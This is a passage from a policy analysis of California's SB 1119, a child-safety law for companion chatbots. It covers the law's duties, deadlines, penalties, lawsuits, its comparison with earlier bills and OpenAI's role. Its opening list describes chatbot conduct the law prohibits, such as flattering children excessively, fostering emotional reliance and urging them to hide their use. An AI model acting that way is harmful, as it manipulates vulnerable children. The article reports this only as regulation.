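- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- flattering the child excessively
- discouraging breaks, or urging the child to hide their use of it

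A company could comply with the rule on alerting parents without warning a parent before a child is harmed. If it finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked or give the child a direct route to a crisis line, and it could always choose the crisis line. *A Victory for Children*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office about the bill's final passage, mentions required notice to parents but not this alternative. After a death or serious self-harm linked to the conversations, the company must tell a parent if practicable. It must also keep the relevant messages for at least three years, which should help families who want to use them in court.

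A company may not sell a child's data or use it for purposes beyond running the service, keeping users safe and meeting legal obligations. It may not use personal information from a child's chats or data from other companies' sites to target adverts. It can still show adverts related to products the child expresses interest in during a session, if it labels them and doesn't build a profile from that information. The law doesn't expressly forbid training AI on children's conversations, although the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, had asked for a ban. To do so, a company would have to argue that the training was necessary to provide or maintain the service.

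Outside auditors must check compliance every two years. The company sends a summary to the attorney general and posts a shorter one on its website. The attorney general can demand the full report "for cause" but must keep it confidential.

### Dates, penalties and lawsuits

GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which takes effect in stages:

- 1 January 2027: the age rule starts, since it has no later date of its own.
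- 1 July 2027: most duties start, including those on risk assessments, default settings, crisis response, advertising and data.
- 1 January 2028: the attorney general must have a public system for complaints, and companies must have tested their safety settings with children and parents.
- 1 January 2029: existing chatbots must have had their first audit.
- 1 January 2032: the audit rule reaches companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue.

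SB 1119's staggered effective dates seem to leave a gap. The bill deletes the parts of SB 243 that protect known minors, including the three-hour reminders and the measures against sexually explicit material. The deletion has no delayed date, so it should take effect in January 2027, six months before the replacements. The drafters may not have intended the gap. The deletion resolves TechNet's complaint that the two laws overlapped, and the Assembly committee had suggested aligning them.

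The attorney general, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can seek penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A company with 100,000 child users in California and no parental controls could therefore face up to $500 million for one negligent violation. Under the Act, the same failure might have cost as little as $1,000.

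Under SB 1119, a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can sue over violations of the rules on crisis response, safeguards, default settings, AI notices and prohibited conduct. They can recover actual damages and reasonable legal fees. A claim for emotional harm requires "serious emotional distress", and a claim for financial harm must exceed $1,000. Families can't sue under SB 1119 over a missing risk assessment or audit, a failure to determine age, or a breach of the advertising and data rules.

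The 15-year-old in Fresno from the earlier example would be better protected against the harm itself. Her chatbot would have to stop after two hours a day unless her parents had changed the limit, and the company would have to take reasonable measures to stop it playing her boyfriend. If the company failed, her family could seek the $15,000 cost of her therapy and compensation for her distress if it was serious enough. But the family would lose the possible $100,000 claim for missing reminders, because SB 1119 repeals the three-hour rule and offers no fixed sum per violation in its place.

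### Comparison with AB 1064 and the Act

AB 1064 was close to a ban on chatbots for children, whereas the Act would have let companies offer them if they managed the risks. SB 1119 takes the Act's approach, but on several points its rules are closer to AB 1064 or to what the Act's critics wanted.

| Issue | AB 1064 | The Act | SB 1119 | Whose position is the law closer to? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
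| Age assurance | Central rule applied to children | Company estimates age, or may use a device or app store signal | Company must use the state's age signal first, or protect all users as children | The Act's critics, who wanted the state signal to stay central |
| Definition of harm | Six kinds of harmful behaviour, including some that cause no physical injury | Significant physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence | Physical, financial, severe psychological, privacy and discrimination harms | AB 1064 and the Act's critics |
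| Restricted features | No chatbot foreseeably capable of the listed behaviour | Reasonable measures; romance restricted only in some cases | Reasonable measures; all simulated romance covered; default time limits | The Act on method, its critics on romance |
| Audits | None in the final version | Every year, with full reports to the attorney general | Every two years, with summaries to the attorney general and the public | The Act, though less demanding |
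| Private right of action | Yes, for actual harm | None for the new duties | Yes, for actual harm from breaches of some duties | AB 1064 |
| Ease of amendment | Majority vote | Two-thirds vote, and changes must further the measure's purposes | Majority vote | AB 1064 and the Act's critics |

On age assurance, AB 1064 offers little to compare with because it was mainly a rule about the product.

SB 1119 gained its rule on romance over the summer. The June version had no specific rule on it, and several groups then asked for a ban on simulated intimacy, affection or friendship. Some pointed to a New York bill that built on AB 1064's language. The enacted law bars simulated romance and encouragement of emotional reliance, but not friendship. *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots*, a fact sheet on AB 1064 from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, had listed "harmful emotional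 attachment" among that bill's targets, so the new rules on reliance serve one of that bill's aims.

The Act was stronger than SB 1119 in a few places. It required yearly audits. It also required companies to prevent the promotion of isolation from family and friends, which SB 1119 does not expressly do. Its duty to alert linked parents was not limited to imminent threats.

### Did the law build on OpenAI's work?

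On 28 August, the day of the last amendments, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom that SB 1119 built on measures the company had "long supported and advanced", including through its "leadership" on the Act.

Assembly committee staff wrote that SB 1119 and AB 2023 "seek to build on the framework proposed in the initiative". The texts support this description, since both the Act and the law combine age assurance with risk assessments, a published safety policy, parental controls that companies must promote, and confidential audits. Some small details also match, such as the ban on chatbots asking for purchases to keep a relationship going.

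In April, Wicks's office described the bills as building on SB 243. Padilla's August release credited SB 243 and AB 1064 and did not mention the Act. Legislators have a reason to emphasise their own earlier bills, and OpenAI had a reason to emphasise the Act, so the committee analysis is better evidence than either side's account.

The phrase "long supported" is harder to defend, because OpenAI had lobbied against AB 1064 less than a year earlier, and its first initiative, in December 2025, would have added almost nothing to SB 243. The letter listed seven kinds of provision that OpenAI supported, from age determination to limits on targeted advertising. None concerned penalties or lawsuits, which were among the main differences between the new law and the Act.

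OpenAI also wanted to protect memory, which it called "integral" to ChatGPT's version for teenagers in the letter. It said that policymakers had tried to preserve responsible uses of memory. The June version would have deleted children's conversations within 48 hours by default. Legislators then moved part of the way towards OpenAI's position. The enacted law allows memory by default for 16- and 17-year-olds under certain conditions, but not for younger teenagers, whom OpenAI also wanted to reach.

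Several other August changes matched requests that the committee had recorded from industry groups. Besides dropping punitive damages, legislators replaced yearly risk assessments with assessments before major releases. They also replaced a contested definition of "sycophantic" with specific conduct such as excessive flattery. Severe psychological harm stayed in the law, although trade groups had wanted it removed. Not all the looser rules came from industry, since Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, had asked for audits every two years.

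OpenAI could accept many of the stricter rules with little change. Its letter said that its own guidelines for users under 18 already prohibited romantic engagement, encouragement of emotional dependence and claims to be human. In *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children's Online Safety Bills Into Law* (2026), technology lawyer Kandi Parsons said that large companies supported the California laws because companies that pay for safety controls prefer their competitors to face the same requirements. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that OpenAI endorsed four state bills, including one on children and companion chatbots, while asking Congress for national rules on advanced AI.

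OpenAI's claim therefore fairly describes the law's framework, but it is misleading if taken to mean that legislators adopted OpenAI's terms. They rejected the Act's limits on lawsuits, its narrow definition of harm and its two-thirds rule.

### Who supported the bill

Some of the Act's best-known opponents backed SB 1119. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which had helped organise the February letter against the Act, registered its support, and so did Encode AI. In its letter supporting the bill, the advocacy group Children Now criticised the Act for "numerous loopholes, partial protections, and serious limitations" on enforcement. Encode AI and Children Now also wanted a stronger bill.

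Fairplay and EPIC, two of the opponents, do not appear on the lists of registered supporters in the April and July analyses, although EPIC had said in March that it would be eager to work with California legislators. Their absence does not necessarily mean they opposed the bill, because national groups often leave state bills to local allies. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego opposed the bill in April as too weak on emotional manipulation, but by July it was offering to support the bill if legislators amended it.

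Common Sense Media appears on the July list but not the April one. Neither list includes OpenAI or the coalition, though either could have registered later, and a coalition member could have registered under its own name. But the coalition had launched in March to campaign for stronger AI protections for children, and by July the main bill on that subject had passed the Senate without the coalition's registered support.

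TechNet, a trade association to which OpenAI belonged in 2025, opposed SB 1119 unless legislators amended it, and objected to the audits and the right to sue. OpenAI may not have agreed with those objections.

### What did the coalition contribute?

The best argument that the coalition had influence is that OpenAI was paying for a campaign to win legislators over to the Act's framework, and they passed a law that built on it. Padilla's first amendments also came only eight days after the launch.

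Legislators did not need the coalition to learn about the framework. Hiltachk's firm had filed the Act's text in January, and Common Sense Media, an ally of Bauer-Kahan in 2025, could explain it to them directly. The March amendments also let families sue, which the Act had not allowed for breaches of its new duties. This would be an unlikely first result if the coalition had won legislators over to OpenAI's terms. The Assembly members named in the recruiting emails denied discussing any bill with the coalition. An endorsement can influence a legislator who never meets the organisers, so the coalition may still have had some effect, but nobody has identified a clause or a vote that it changed.

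California would probably have passed some law anyway. Newsom had promised a new bill when he vetoed AB 1064. On 26 January, before the coalition sent its first recruiting emails, the Senate voted 38 to 0 for SB 300, another of Padilla's chatbot bills, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300* (2026). Padilla also had a bill to ban toys containing companion chatbots until 2031. AB 1064 and SB 243 had already passed the legislature, and bereaved families were still pressing for action.

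That evidence bears more on whether there would have been a law than on what it would have contained. The Act probably shaped SB 1119's structure. SB 300 mainly tightened SB 243's rule on sexually explicit material. Without the Act, legislators might have extended SB 243 in the same way or revised AB 1064's ban, and they might not have adopted such a detailed system of audits and parental controls.

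The possibility of a ballot measure may have helped too. In April the California Chamber of Commerce (2026) and its allies opposed SB 1119 unless legislators amended it, but praised it for keeping the subject in the legislature, "where it belongs", rather than in ballot initiatives. Industry groups that disliked the bill therefore had a reason to negotiate instead of just trying to block it. The threat weakened after the June deadline for the November ballot, though the ballot committee was still open in mid-August, according to an Assembly analysis.

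These effects came from the Act and the money behind it. The nonprofits' endorsements seem to have added little. OpenAI's own public endorsement may have mattered more, because Newsom had vetoed AB 1064 after heavy industry lobbying and could now sign a bill that the maker of ChatGPT supported.

### OpenAI and Common Sense Media after the law

The argument about ChatGPT itself continued despite the partnership. In its letter, OpenAI had presented ChatGPT for Teens, the version for users aged 13 to 17, as proof that it was already putting the law's protections into practice. In October 2026, Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk.

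The rating did not mean that OpenAI had broken SB 1119, since most of the law's duties do not start until July 2027. It does suggest that neither the January partnership nor the OpenAI Foundation's openly declared support for Common Sense Media's safety institute had stopped the group from criticising the company's products. It also weakens OpenAI's use of the Act as evidence of its safety record, because its partner on the Act had judged its main product for teenagers unsafe.

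State governments were challenging the same record in court. The eight attorneys general who sued in October mainly accused OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims about its products, including to parents, as Bernard and Hendrix explain. Florida had filed a similar suit in June, and more state suits followed in November.
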